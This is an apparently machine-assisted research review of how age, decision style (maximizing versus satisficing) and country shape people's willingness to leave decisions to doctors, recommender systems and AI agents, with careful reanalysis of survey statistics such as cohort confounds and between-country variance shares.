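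Deferring to doctors in old age doesn't mean becoming more dependent on others in general. *Age Differences in Social Decision-Making Preferences and Perceived Ability* (2023) found that people's preference for involving others in their decisions fell with age until about 50, rose slightly until about 60, and then fell again. People who thought they were worse at making decisions than others their age were keener to involve someone else. A man of 75 might therefore consult fewer people than he did at 30 about where to live or what to buy, but still leave the choice of heart medication to his cardiologist because he can't judge it himself.

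### Separating age from birth cohort and period

In the 2002 General Social Survey, a 75-year-old respondent had been born in about 1927 and a 45-year-old in about 1957. The older respondent may have wanted less control because people change as they age. Or he may have wanted just as little at 45, because he grew up when patients rarely questioned doctors. The second explanation is a cohort effect, a difference between people born at different times. A period effect is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time, such as a new law requiring doctors to explain alternatives.

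Reed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between age and the number of options wanted among their older participants, so the oldest tended to want the fewest. They took this as some evidence against a cohort effect. But a cohort effect could produce the same correlation, because these participants were born up to 34 years apart and the oldest people in a single survey are always those born earliest. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that only a study following people over time could settle the matter.

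The peak at 45 in the American survey is equally ambiguous. It may be the age at which people are most confident about dealing with doctors, or it may be particular to the generation born in the late 1950s. In a hypothetical 2022 repeat with the same questions, the peak should still be at about 45 if age explains it, but at about 65 if the generation does. A period effect that was the same for everyone would raise or lower the whole curve without moving the peak.

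*Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 115 studies published between 1980 and 2007. In 63 percent of them, most patients preferred to share decisions. The figure rose from 50 percent for studies before 2000 to 71 percent for studies from 2000 onwards.

These are percentages of studies, not patients, so they may exaggerate the change. If the typical share of patients who preferred sharing rose only from 48 to 53 percent, a narrow majority would prefer it in many more studies. Chewning and colleagues also found that the results depended on the patient group and the questionnaire, either of which could have changed between the earlier and later studies.

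If the trend is real, it could be a period effect, with people of all ages coming to expect more say. It could also happen without anyone changing their mind, as older patients die and younger ones replace them. But replacement is slow. If a sixth of adults are replaced over a decade, and the newcomers are 30 percentage points keener on sharing than the people they replace, the average rises by only 5 points. (These figures are invented.)

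Combining the two sources doesn't solve the problem, because age, birth year and survey year are tied together:

survey year = birth year + age.

Suppose the share of decisions people want to make themselves falls by 1 percentage point with each year of age, but social change raises it by 1 point for everyone each calendar year. Now suppose instead that age and calendar year have no effect, and that people born in each year want a share 1 point higher than people born the year before. Both accounts predict that in any survey 70-year-olds will be 20 points below 50-year-olds, that 70-year-olds in 2020 will be 10 points above 70-year-olds in 2010, and that someone surveyed in both years will give the same answer. Because the two accounts make the same predictions for every age and survey date, no amount of data on age and dates can show which is correct.

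Following the same people over time removes cohort differences, but it can't separate ageing from period effects because people get older as the calendar advances. Surveying new people of the same age every few years removes the effect of ageing but mixes cohort and period effects. Using both methods with the same questions would at least reveal bends in the pattern, such as a peak that stays at one age.

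Researchers can use outside information to help separate period effects from the effects of age. If one country starts requiring doctors to explain alternatives and a similar neighbour doesn't, a sudden gap between them is good evidence of a period effect. Researchers could then subtract that effect before estimating how people change with age.

### How perceived control changes over adulthood

People might defer more in old age because they feel less able to affect what happens. The lifespan theory predicts that people's actual ability to do so declines while their desire for control stays strong. Chopik and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, which mostly found that perceived control rises or stays level until middle age and falls late in life. In their own international surveys, however, it fell slightly with age.

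Chopik and colleagues also analysed questionnaires that 10,811 Americans completed on a website between 2009 and 2018. Belief in free will was strongest among young and middle-aged adults and weakest among the oldest, but older adults were also less likely than younger ones to believe that fate had already determined their future. If older patients leave more decisions to doctors, it probably isn't because they are more fatalistic. Age explained only about 1 percent of the variance in each belief, so neither could account for much of the difference between older and younger patients.

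Some studies find that perceived control rises again among the very old. Part of this rise may only reflect who survives, because people with high perceived control tend to live longer. If two men of 80 rate their control at 4 and 8 out of 10, their average is 6. If the first dies and the second rates himself 7 at the age of 90, the average has risen to 7, even though the survivor feels less in control than he did. The same problem could affect studies of who wants to decide, if people who want an active role also live longer.

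The earlier studies' midlife peak in perceived control resembles the peak at 45 in the American survey of patients. People may want to decide when they feel most able to affect the result, but the two peaks come from different people answering different questions.

### Age, familiarity and delegation to AI

Older people who leave a decision to a doctor aren't necessarily willing to leave it to an AI agent. The patients who wanted someone else to decide about life support named family members as often as doctors, and an agent with a doctor's knowledge still wouldn't be a relative. A patient who defers to a doctor because the doctor is legally and professionally responsible for the result might not defer to an equally accurate agent.

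Age groups may also differ in how much they have used AI, which can distort comparisons between them, as it can between graduates and non-graduates. Suppose people in their twenties are more willing than people in their seventies to let an agent pay their bills, but the gap disappears when researchers compare people with the same experience of AI. Researchers might then conclude that age doesn't matter and that older people will delegate just as much with some practice.

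That may be right, but some of the older people may lack experience because they tried an agent, disliked giving up their decisions, and stopped using it. Adjusting for experience would then hide part of the difference in preference. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving a random half of each age group several months of practice with an agent. If practice closed the age gap, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause.

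So far, there is stronger evidence for showing older users a shorter list than for deciding for them. A short list does little harm if users can easily ask for more options, but if an agent buys the wrong insurance, the mistake may be hard to undo. Varying users' authority by age would be especially risky if the differences come from when people were born rather than how old they are. The 45-year-olds who most wanted an active role in 2002 will be 75 in 2032, and may be no more willing to let someone else decide than they were then.

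## Maximizers, satisficers and the use of recommendation systems

People of the same age also differ in how many options they want. A man of forty might read reviews of thirty washing machines to find the best one, while his sister buys the first that fits her kitchen and budget. Psychologists would call him a maximizer and her a satisficer. This difference could affect how people use recommendation systems, which pick or rank items for users who are free to ignore them, but it isn't obvious which of the two would rely on these systems more. She might accept the first suggestion because it is good enough, and he might accept it because he thinks the system can identify the best machine.

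### Good enough or the best

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people can't choose in the way economic theory assumed, because they have too little information and can't process enough of it. He thought they satisfice instead. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) describes a satisficer as someone who has a rough idea of how much each option would please her and a threshold for what is acceptable. She considers options as she meets them and takes the first one above the threshold. If she later comes across something better, she can switch to it, but she doesn't go looking.

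Suppose a satisficer is booking a hotel, and one in five is good enough for her. She will look at five hotels on average before booking, whether the website lists 50 or 5,000. A maximizer would have to look at all of them to be sure of finding the best. If he stops after 200 of the 5,000, he may still wonder about the rest. A longer list therefore makes the maximizer's search harder but barely affects the satisficer's.

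Simon thought maximizing was beyond anyone's ability. Schwartz and colleagues proposed that some people try anyway, and wrote the Maximization Scale to identify them. People rate 13 statements from 1 to 7, including "I never settle for second best" and "Renting videos is really difficult". Schwartz and colleagues gave the scale to 1,747 people, including students, health workers, people at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. Those with higher scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Among 102 students who completed the scale four times over nine months, first scores correlated with later ones at 0.73 to 0.82, so the scale seems to measure something fairly stable.

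Regret may explain much of the link between maximizing and unhappiness. The correlation between maximizing and happiness went from −0.25 to −0.08 when Schwartz and colleagues accounted for regret, though they caution that this doesn't establish what causes what. The wording of the scale may also contribute, because one statement is about often fantasizing about a very different life, and an unhappy person would probably agree with that whether or not she is a maximizer.

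### Better-paid jobs and less satisfaction

Maximizers might be less happy and still choose better. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, tested this with 548 students from 11 colleges and universities who were looking for their first job after graduation. The students answered most of the Maximization Scale in the autumn and reported on their job search in the autumn, February and May. Students in the upper half of the scale found jobs paying $44,515 a year on average, compared with $37,085 for the lower half. Yet they were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted (7.02 against 7.58 out of 9), and they felt more stressed, worried and tired throughout the search.

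Part of the $7,430 gap comes from other differences, since maximizers were more common among men and at top universities. Each extra point on the nine-point maximizing scale went with $2,630 more in salary when gender, age, university rank, grades and subject were held constant. That implies a gap of roughly $4,400 between the two halves. Maximizing explained an additional 4 percent of the variance in salary and 7 percent in satisfaction. These estimates come from fewer than 130 students, because many had left the study or hadn't yet accepted a job. The students also rated their satisfaction before they started work.

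The maximizers relied more on careers offices, expert rankings, their families' advice and comparisons with classmates, and this statistically explained part of their higher pay. Maximizers may therefore be keen users of recommendations. But every student still chose which job to accept, and the maximizers' lower satisfaction was linked to fantasizing about other jobs and wishing they had pursued more options. An agent that presented a maximizer with a single excellent offer might leave him wondering about the ones it had rejected.

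### High standards, long searches and difficult decisions

Two people can get the same score on the Maximization Scale for different reasons. *A short form of the Maximization Scale* (Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues, 2008) uses existing datasets from several countries to identify three parts of the scale: high standards, searching for alternatives, and difficulty deciding. It also introduces a shorter version with two statements for each part. The table gives correlations for the 61 adults who completed this version in one of the paper's studies.

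| Part | One of its statements | Regret | Satisfaction with life | Happiness | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High standards | Never settling for second best | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Search | Trying other radio stations even when fairly satisfied | 0.31 | −0.28 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Difficulty | Finding it hard to shop for a friend's gift | 0.24 | −0.21 | −0.31 | 0.30 |

In a sample this small, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.25 to differ significantly from zero. But Nenkov and colleagues also found in larger datasets that high standards had little to do with happiness or depression. They concluded that maximizers suffer from long searches and difficult decisions, not from having high standards.

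Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, argued that many of the scale's statements had little to do with pursuing the best option. They wrote a scale that is mostly about high standards, and scores on it were unrelated to life satisfaction. Another group kept search and difficulty in its scale but left out high standards. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reported that there were 11 published scales.

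Cheek and Schwartz argue that maximizing combines a goal, choosing the best option, with a strategy, seeking out and comparing alternatives. They treat regret and difficulty as possible causes or results of maximizing, so researchers can't use a maximizing scale that includes them to study whether maximizing makes decisions difficult. They also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. A satisficer might insist on a surgeon who has done an operation 500 times, but will stop looking after finding one.

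On this definition, someone who wants the best product and buys whatever *Consumer Reports* rates highest is not a maximizer, because he has the goal but not the strategy. The definition is reasonable for a theory of search, but it leaves out people who want the best and are happy for someone else to find it, who are important for research on delegation.

### Maximizing in the United States, Western Europe and China

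The harm from maximizing may also depend on where people live. *The tyranny of choice* (Roets, Schwartz and Guan, 2012) compared 307 adults in the United States, 263 in Western Europe and 218 in China. In the two Western samples, maximizers reported lower well-being than satisficers, and regret statistically explained the difference. Chinese maximizers also reported more regret, but their well-being was no lower.

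Roets and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for each part of the scale, although the results for high standards differed between the United States and Europe. They argue that an imperfect choice matters more to people in societies that treat individual choice as the way to happiness. If so, an agent that shortened the search might improve an American maximizer's life more than a Chinese maximizer's.

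A simpler explanation is that a study of 218 people could easily miss a weak link with well-being. Another is that the scale may measure maximizing less accurately in China, which would weaken any correlation there. Some of its statements mention renting videos and listening to the car radio, which Nenkov and colleagues acknowledge are specific to certain cultures.

Results from Japan don't fit a simple division between Western and other countries. *Are maximizers unhappier than satisficers?* reports that Japanese maximizers were more depressed and less happy than satisficers, whether maximizing was measured with Schwartz and colleagues' scale or Diab and colleagues'. American maximizers were less happy than satisficers on the Schwartz scale but happier on the Diab scale. A study using only one of these scales could therefore find the two countries either alike or opposite.

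Average scores don't show a clear cultural divide either. In Nenkov and colleagues' data, a Chinese sample averaged 4.20 out of 7, while the averages of seven American samples ranged from 3.46 to 4.57. The highest and lowest American averages were further apart than the Chinese average was from any American one.

### What each part implies for handing over a decision

The three parts of the original scale suggest different attitudes to delegation, although these are inferences from what the statements measure. People who want the best would probably delegate a decision only if they believed the system chose better than they do, so their use of it would depend heavily on its track record.

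People who like to search may let software collect and sort the options but object if it shows them only one. People who find decisions difficult may be glad to hand them to almost anyone or anything, even a mediocre system, though some might postpone them instead. As with the Desirability of Control Scale, a total score adds different tendencies together, so it could be unrelated to delegation even if each part had a strong effect.

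There is little evidence on how people behave. Nenkov and colleagues asked 176 adults to divide an imaginary $10,000 among ten investment funds, and gave each person one of three versions of the scale. Higher scorers on the six-statement version said they had taken longer to decide (a correlation of 0.32) and read more of the information (0.33). With the original version, the correlations were only 0.04 and 0.06. Nenkov and colleagues took this as support for the six-statement version, but with about 60 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Participants also reported their own behavior, and had no adviser who could decide for them.

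Cheek and Schwartz cite a 2015 study by Shiner in which maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied after reversible ones, at least in the short term. If the same is true when software decides, maximizers might especially value being able to cancel an agent's purchase.

### Five ways of getting a recommendation

Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen (2011), in *Each to his own*, tested directly whether different users need different kinds of recommender. In an online experiment, they compared five ways of interacting with a system that recommends energy-saving measures. The system was attribute-based, which means that it judged each measure by features such as its cost. A simple version of the calculation is

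score = weight of savings × savings + weight of ease × ease.

Suppose insulating the loft rates 9 for savings and 2 for ease, while changing the light bulbs rates 3 and 9. For a user who gives savings a weight of 0.8 and ease a weight of 0.2, insulation scores 7.6 and bulbs score 4.2. If she reverses the weights, insulation scores 3.4 and bulbs score 7.8. (These ratings are invented.)

A recommendation system can ask users for their weights (explicit elicitation), infer them from what users look at and choose (implicit elicitation), or do both (a hybrid system). A much simpler system ignores weights and shows everyone the same list of popular items.

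Knijnenburg and colleagues asked users how much control they felt they had, how well they understood the system, how much they trusted it, and how satisfied they were with the interface and their choices. They also considered users' knowledge of the subject, general tendency to trust, and persistence. Most users, especially experts, were most satisfied with the hybrid. Novices and maximizers seemed to do better with the plain list of popular items.

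The result for novices is easy to understand, since someone who knows little about insulation can't say how much weight to give its features. The result for maximizers is more surprising, because they are supposed to want to compare many options. But each time a maximizer changes a weight, a different option may come out best, so he has no natural stopping point. A list of what other people chose also gives him an outside standard, like the rankings that maximizing students consulted in their job searches.

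This explanation is uncertain because the conclusions about maximizers are based on fewer people than the overall comparison. If the researchers identified maximizers by their persistence, the result may have more to do with long searches than with wanting the best. Users made the final choice with every interface, so even a strong preference for the popular list wouldn't show that maximizers want a system to decide for them.

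Still, the results show why the interface with the best average rating may be the wrong one for many people. In an invented example, 70 percent of users rate a hybrid at 8 and a popular list at 6, while the other 30 percent rate them at 5 and 7. Giving everyone the hybrid produces an average of 7.1. Giving each user the interface they rate higher would raise this to 7.7. But if the developer has to guess each user's type and is right only 70 percent of the time, the average falls back to 7.1, because the gains for some users are cancelled by losses for others.

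Letting people switch between interfaces avoids some of these mistakes. Kleemann, Loepp and Ziegler (2022) built an imaginary online shop with four tools for finding products, and noted that people use several methods before choosing an item. They also cite evidence that knowledge of the subject affects which method people prefer. The same person may know a lot about cameras and nothing about boilers, so a correct guess about which tool they prefer in one part of the shop could be wrong in another.

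### Chatbots and shopping agents

Since Knijnenburg and colleagues' experiment, it has become much easier to tell a system what you want. A shopper can ask a chatbot for a quiet washing machine under £400 and get a few suggestions with reasons, without setting any weights. This may reduce the popular list's advantage for novices. Chatbots could help or hurt maximizers, because each comparison takes less effort but they can keep asking for more.

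AI agents can now complete the purchase as well. No published experiment seems to have measured maximizing and then observed which purchases people leave to an AI agent. Recent surveys cover shoppers in general, and some come from companies that sell services to online shops. The e-commerce company ChannelEngine surveyed 4,500 consumers in the United States, the UK and other European countries in 2026, according to BriefGlance's *The AI Paradox*. It found that 58 percent had used AI to research products, but only 17 percent felt comfortable letting it complete a transaction. In a PSE Consulting survey reported by TechRound, 14 percent said they follow an AI assistant's top recommendation without checking alternatives.

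This doesn't show that most shoppers are maximizers, since a satisficer who doesn't trust the assistant will check alternatives too. Someone might also gladly let an agent pick his washing machine but not use his bank card.

A better test would separately measure people's wish for the best option, their urge to search and their difficulty deciding. Half of the participants could get an agent that shows the options it rejected, and the other half an agent that shows only its choice. If people keep decisions because they like to search, seeing the rejected options should make the keenest searchers more willing to let the agent choose, and have less effect on everyone else.

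The people who shop with chatbots now may be a poor guide to how others will use them later. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2026) cites findings that only 2.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy, and that people who shop with chatbots tend to be better educated and more experienced with digital technology. If these early users are also more confident stating their preferences, they may like detailed controls as much as the energy experts did. A developer who designed an agent around their feedback could then make it harder for later novices to use.

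## Cross-national surveys on letting AI decide

In Hornsey and colleagues' 27-nation survey, differences between nations accounted for about a tenth of the variance in desire for control. Willingness to let AI decide could differ more than that, because governments, schools and newspapers present AI very differently in different countries. Few surveys ask about this willingness directly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that most comparisons between countries measure attitudes to AI or trust in it, not what people want from it.

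### Four roles in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It analyses an online survey that Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia, ran in July and August 2023. The sample was 30,994 adult internet users in 35 countries, excluding people who completed less than half of the survey.

Respondents used a four-point scale, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, to rate four statements: that they would use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks, use an AI service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health problem, let an AI teacher teach their child, and let an AI doctor diagnose them. Yankouskaya and colleagues counted anyone who somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement as willing to delegate that role to AI.

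All figures in the table are percentages of people willing. The last three columns are predictions from a statistical model.

| Role | Average of 35 countries | Lowest and highest country | Low and high trust in online information | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7 | 50.8–89.2 | 82.0–90.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| Mental-health advisor | 60.6 | 33.0–85.9 | 56.7–76.8 | 71.3 | 63.6 |
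| Teacher | 49.8 | 24.9–77.4 | 38.2–61.6 | 56.7 | 43.0 |
| Doctor | 45.3 | 25.6–71.3 | 30.4–54.5 | 49.3 | 34.8 |

The predictions are for someone of average general willingness. For the companion, every prediction is higher than the share of respondents who agreed, because people who strongly dislike the idea lower that share more than enthusiasts raise it.

Trust in online information, measured by a single question, predicted willingness to accept an AI doctor better than any other trait in the model. People one standard deviation above the average in trust were about 24 percentage points more likely to accept one than people one standard deviation below it. The article describes the scoring inconsistently, defining 5 as complete trust but also describing higher scores as meaning less trust. The rest of the analysis assumes that more trust goes with more willingness, which is the more plausible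 direction.

Women were less willing than men in every role, and the gap was widest for the doctor and the teacher. This gap was almost the same among people with low and high trust in online information, so a lack of that trust doesn't explain it. Yankouskaya and colleagues cite research in which women saw more risk than men in health and care, and other research in which women used generative AI less. Their model doesn't include experience with AI, so they can't separate these explanations.

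People who were more optimistic about the future were modestly more willing, by 5 to 11 points. More anxious people were slightly more willing to accept an AI teacher or mental-health advisor, by about 6 points each. Loneliness made almost no difference, even for the companion. This is less surprising if people imagined an assistant that helps with errands, which is closer to what the statement described than an artificial friend.

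### How a 30-point gap fits with an 8 percent share

After adjusting for all these traits, Yankouskaya and colleagues found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the most willing, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea were in the middle, and France, Sweden and the UK were among the least willing. They conclude that country independently has a strong influence. But the gap compares only the two most extreme of 35 countries, so it doesn't show how much a person's country helps predict their answer.

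The between-country share of variance is a better guide, and it's possible to calculate it from the published statistics. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing. Once it has accounted for the role and the measured traits, three sources of variance remain:

- differences between countries, with a variance of 0.541;
- differences between people in the same country in how willing they are in general;
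- everything else, such as one person's unusual liking for AI teachers but not AI doctors, with a variance that this kind of model fixes at about 3.29.

Yankouskaya and colleagues report an adjusted intraclass correlation of 0.52, which means that countries and individuals together make up 52 percent of the remaining variance. The 3.29 must therefore be the other 48 percent:

total variance = 3.29 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 6.85

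share between countries = 0.541 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 8 percent

share between individuals = 52 − 8 = 44 percent.

Yankouskaya and colleagues do not report these shares, which were calculated for this report. A cruder calculation from the raw percentages supports them. If 45.3 percent of people accept an AI doctor, the variance of their yes-or-no answers is 0.453 × 0.547, or about 0.248. The countries' percentages have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, which is a variance of 0.0144, or 6 percent of the total. The same method gives 8 percent for the teacher, 9 percent for the companion and 11 percent for the mental-health advisor.

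An 8 percent share is compatible with a 30-point gap because people in the same country differ even more. The model predicts that an average man has an 89 percent chance of accepting an AI companion. By a rough calculation, this would be 97 percent in a country two standard deviations above the average and 65 percent in a country two below, a gap of 32 points. For two men in the same country whose general willingness was two standard deviations above and below the average, the chances would be above 99 percent and about 20 percent.

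Suppose a developer wants to guess whether a user would accept an AI doctor. Guessing "no" for everyone would be right about 55 percent of the time. Guessing the majority answer in the user's country would be right about 60 percent of the time, if the countries' percentages follow a bell curve. Knowing the country would help most in the few countries at either end of the range and very little where opinion is evenly split.

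Country is still a better predictor than any single trait in the model. A one-standard-deviation difference between countries changes the log-odds by 0.74, compared with 0.51 or less for trust. The variance between countries was 0.75 before Yankouskaya and colleagues added the measured traits, which explain some of it. If individuals varied about as much in that simpler model as in the full one, differences between countries made up about 10 percent of the total variance, close to the figure for desire for control in the 27-nation survey.

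### What people agreed to

Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish accepting AI, which means using it, from delegating to it, which means giving it authority. Their four statements are mostly about acceptance. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a minor problem has not let it decide anything. Letting an AI doctor make a diagnosis is closer to delegation, but the patient can still choose the treatment, ask for a second opinion or ignore the result. A parent who accepts an AI teacher may still choose the school and the subjects.

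A survey like this could even rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a woman in Cairo would happily let an AI diagnose her rash because she wants to choose the cream herself rather than have a doctor choose it. A man in Lyon would refuse because he wants his own doctor to take charge of everything. She agrees with the statement and he disagrees, so she appears more willing to delegate, although she would keep more control over the decision than he would.

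The wording of the statements may also affect how the roles rank. The two most popular statements begin with "I would use" and describe everyday or minor matters, while the other two begin with "I would let" and set no limit on how serious the matter is. With different wording, people might be less willing to let an AI companion manage their day, or more willing to use an AI doctor for a minor complaint. The survey therefore doesn't show that people would give a companion more authority than a doctor.

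All four statements are worded so that agreeing means being willing, so the results can be skewed by people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two countries would really accept an AI doctor. If a fifth of people in one country agree with every statement regardless, and nobody in the other does, the survey results will be 52 percent in the first country and 40 percent in the second.

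This tendency probably can't explain the whole range. If the true figure for the doctor were 25.6 percent in every country, the lowest one reported, about 61 percent of people in the highest country would have to agree automatically to produce its 71.3 percent. But the tendency could easily exaggerate the differences between countries.

A habit of agreeing with statements could also exaggerate how consistent individuals are. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a single factor, general willingness to delegate, fitted the answers to all four statements well, but that habit or a general liking for technology would produce the same pattern. The 44 percent share between individuals is therefore good evidence that people in the same country answer very differently, but not that they differ by that much in how much authority they would give up.

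### Whether the countries are comparable

Yankouskaya and colleagues report no test of measurement invariance in their main article. The survey company had professional translators translate the questions and then translate them back, which should catch obvious mistakes. But a correctly translated question can still mean different things to people in different countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe discussions about AI in education in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all valued accessibility. The Nigerian participants took it to mean good output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalization.

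The samples may also differ between countries. Everyone in the survey was an internet user, and Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that online surveys often include too many urban and educated people. This bias matters more in a country where many people are offline. Their model also leaves out age and education, so differences in age or education could look like differences between countries. The survey was designed to describe each country, and Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that its weighting doesn't suit comparisons between them.

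Another article from the same survey gives figures that conflict with those in Yankouskaya and colleagues' article, which is a further reason for caution. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers grouped the 35 countries into nine cultural clusters. In the Nordic cluster, 32.9 percent would use an AI companion and 17.5 percent would accept an AI teacher. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' article, the lowest figures for any country were 50.8 percent for the companion and 24.9 percent for the teacher. A cluster's average can't be lower than that of every country in it, so the two articles must have counted willingness differently.

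Dropping incomplete questionnaires isn't enough to explain the mismatch. About 11 percent of respondents left theirs incomplete, and even if the second article counted all of them as unwilling, the lowest figure for the companion would be about 45 percent. Both articles rank the regions in a similar order, with Nordic countries low and Arab and South Asian countries high, so that rough order is safer to rely on than any country's percentage.

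### Why willingness might differ between countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between countries. People in some countries may trust their institutions more, have fewer doctors and teachers, or face more stigma when they talk about mental illness. Governments in China, India and the Gulf also present AI as a way to modernize, whereas debate in the West is more about risks and rights. The researchers didn't include country-level measures in their model, so all of these reasons are guesses.

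The lack of doctors is especially important for interpreting the results because the survey didn't specify the alternative to an AI doctor. A farmer two hours from the nearest clinic may be comparing an AI doctor with no doctor, while a man in Stockholm compares it with the doctor he already sees. They could answer differently even if they want the same amount of control. If so, willingness to use an AI doctor would fall as clinics opened in the farmer's country, even if people there wanted as much control as before.

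Another suggestion is that people in tight cultures find it natural for AI to follow formal rules. Like compensatory control theory, this would explain wanting structure more than wanting someone else to decide. Psychologists also usually class South Korea as a tight culture, but it was only in the middle.

Dong, Conway and colleagues tested a more specific explanation in 20 countries. They found that people fear AI in an occupation when they think the job needs traits that AI lacks. For example, people in one country might think a doctor should above all be warm, while people in another put accuracy first. The first group would worry more about an AI doctor even if both groups agreed about what AI can do. Dong and colleagues used this model of individuals to predict how countries differ.

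This means that countries can differ in their fears without differing in how much control people want, and that fears could change as AI improves or as people come to see it as warmer or more accurate. But a person who fears AI in an occupation may still be willing to let it decide, since she may be afraid of losing her job to it or of what it will do to other people.

The study Dolan describes also tested whether people's psychological needs predicted their answers. People who felt more autonomous, meaning more in control of their own decisions, were more willing to have an AI companion or mental-health advisor. Feeling competent was a more consistent predictor, particularly for the AI doctor and AI teacher. Feeling connected to others was the weakest predictor overall.

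Autonomy in this sense is closer to perceived control than to desire for control. The result resembles Rahman and colleagues' finding that people with a more internal locus of control were more accepting of AI.

The researchers measured each need with single-sentence questions, and these answers could be linked to willingness simply because some people rate everything favourably. In South Asia and parts of Europe, autonomy was a stronger predictor of whether people would accept AI in expert roles. But the researchers told Dolan that they could not formally establish that the questions measured the same things across cultures, so these regional differences may partly come from the questions.

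### Control over AI in China and the United States

A smaller study by Ge and colleagues asked people directly about control, which the 35-country survey did not. They based their predictions on the independent and interdependent models of the self, extending these from how people relate to each other to how they relate to their surroundings. If people with an interdependent self see themselves as part of their surroundings, they may be more comfortable with surroundings that influence them, including AI.

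In a pilot study, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants were shown seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows indicating how strongly each influenced the other. They chose the picture closest to their ideal. On a scale where 7 means the person strongly influences the environment, Chinese participants averaged 3.62, compared with 4.47 for European Americans and 4.20 for African Americans. Cultural group accounted for 7 percent of the variance.

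The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, including one that manages a home, one that improves people's well-being and one that finds errors on an assembly line. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it is for people to control what the AI does, and how important it is to feel connected to it. They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with autonomy or one with little autonomy.

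The table gives the average ratings, the percentage of each group who chose each of three descriptions, and the share of variance that cultural group accounted for. The percentages in the last three rows come from the published averages, and the shares of variance in those rows are rough calculations.

| Question | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
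| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% | 16% |
| AI is spontaneous in its tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% | 11% |
| AI sets the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% | 11% |

The Chinese participants rated control as less important than the other groups did, but still well above the midpoint of the scale. The difference was small compared with the variation within each group. A preference for the middle of the scale could also explain this difference, but not the answers about connection, where the Chinese and European American averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint.

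The groups differed much more in the kind of AI they preferred. When Ge and colleagues combined all nine pairs, cultural group accounted for 33 percent of the variance. Part of the difference from the 5 percent for control arises because a total of nine answers contains less random error than a single rating. But the groups also differed more on the single question about autonomy than on the question about control.

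It's less clear what participants thought an AI with autonomy would do. Some may have imagined one that decides how to heat the house to the temperature they chose, and others one that chooses the temperature. Only the second would have much decision authority. The description in which AI sets the terms of interaction is perhaps closer to handing over authority, and the Chinese participants were almost evenly divided on it.

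African Americans valued control about as much as European Americans did, and were between the other two groups in how much they valued connection. Across all nine descriptions, they were also in between, but closer to European Americans. Ge and colleagues had expected this because African Americans are often familiar with both independent and interdependent models of the self. An average for the United States would not show that nearly half of one group and little more than a quarter of another preferred an AI with autonomy.

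Wanting connection statistically explained more of the difference between Chinese and European American preferences than caring less about control did. The theory of independent and interdependent selves is hard to apply to AI because it gives people no special reason to defer to a stranger, but this result suggests that some people may not want AI to be a stranger. Still, Ge and colleagues measured everything at the same time, so people may instead want to feel connected to an AI because they already like the idea of it having influence.

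The Chinese participants were also about nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and 70 percent of them were men, compared with 46 percent of the European Americans. They reported higher positions on their country's income scale and were less familiar with using AI. The main cultural differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for these factors. But culture, age, gender, income and familiarity with AI together explained only about 5 percent of the variance in how important people thought control was, after correcting for the number of predictors.

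About a third of the Chinese participants also failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans, although including them didn't change the results. A bigger limitation is that participants described an ideal AI in an imagined future. That AI would presumably be competent and loyal, so someone who wants it to be autonomous could reasonably refuse to give the same freedom to the AI on her phone.

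### What people ask for in their own words

Statements written by researchers limit what people can say about control. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale avoided this by analysing 1,500 answers to an open question from an existing dataset. The question asked English-speaking online workers in 75 countries to describe in a few sentences how an AI language model should always behave.

About 18 percent objected to AI that promotes a position or tries to influence its users, and only 1 percent wanted AI to do this. More people objected to this than to any other kind of behaviour. Some worried about political or commercial bias. Others cared about their own authority and wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale connect this with a 2020 review by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that people prefer algorithms that advise over algorithms that act.

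The 18 percent combines both reasons, so the share who explicitly asked to keep the decision is smaller. But that doesn't mean everyone else would give it up. The question didn't mention decisions, the answers averaged 40 words, and people may not ask for something they already take for granted. Wheeler and colleagues' survey had the same problem.

Two people who independently classified a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. None of the regional differences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight concerns AI that influences people. The sample is also poorly suited to finding such differences, because everyone answered in English and few respondents came from Africa, Asia or South America. People in Egypt or India who take paid surveys in English may resemble online workers in London more than most of their compatriots do.

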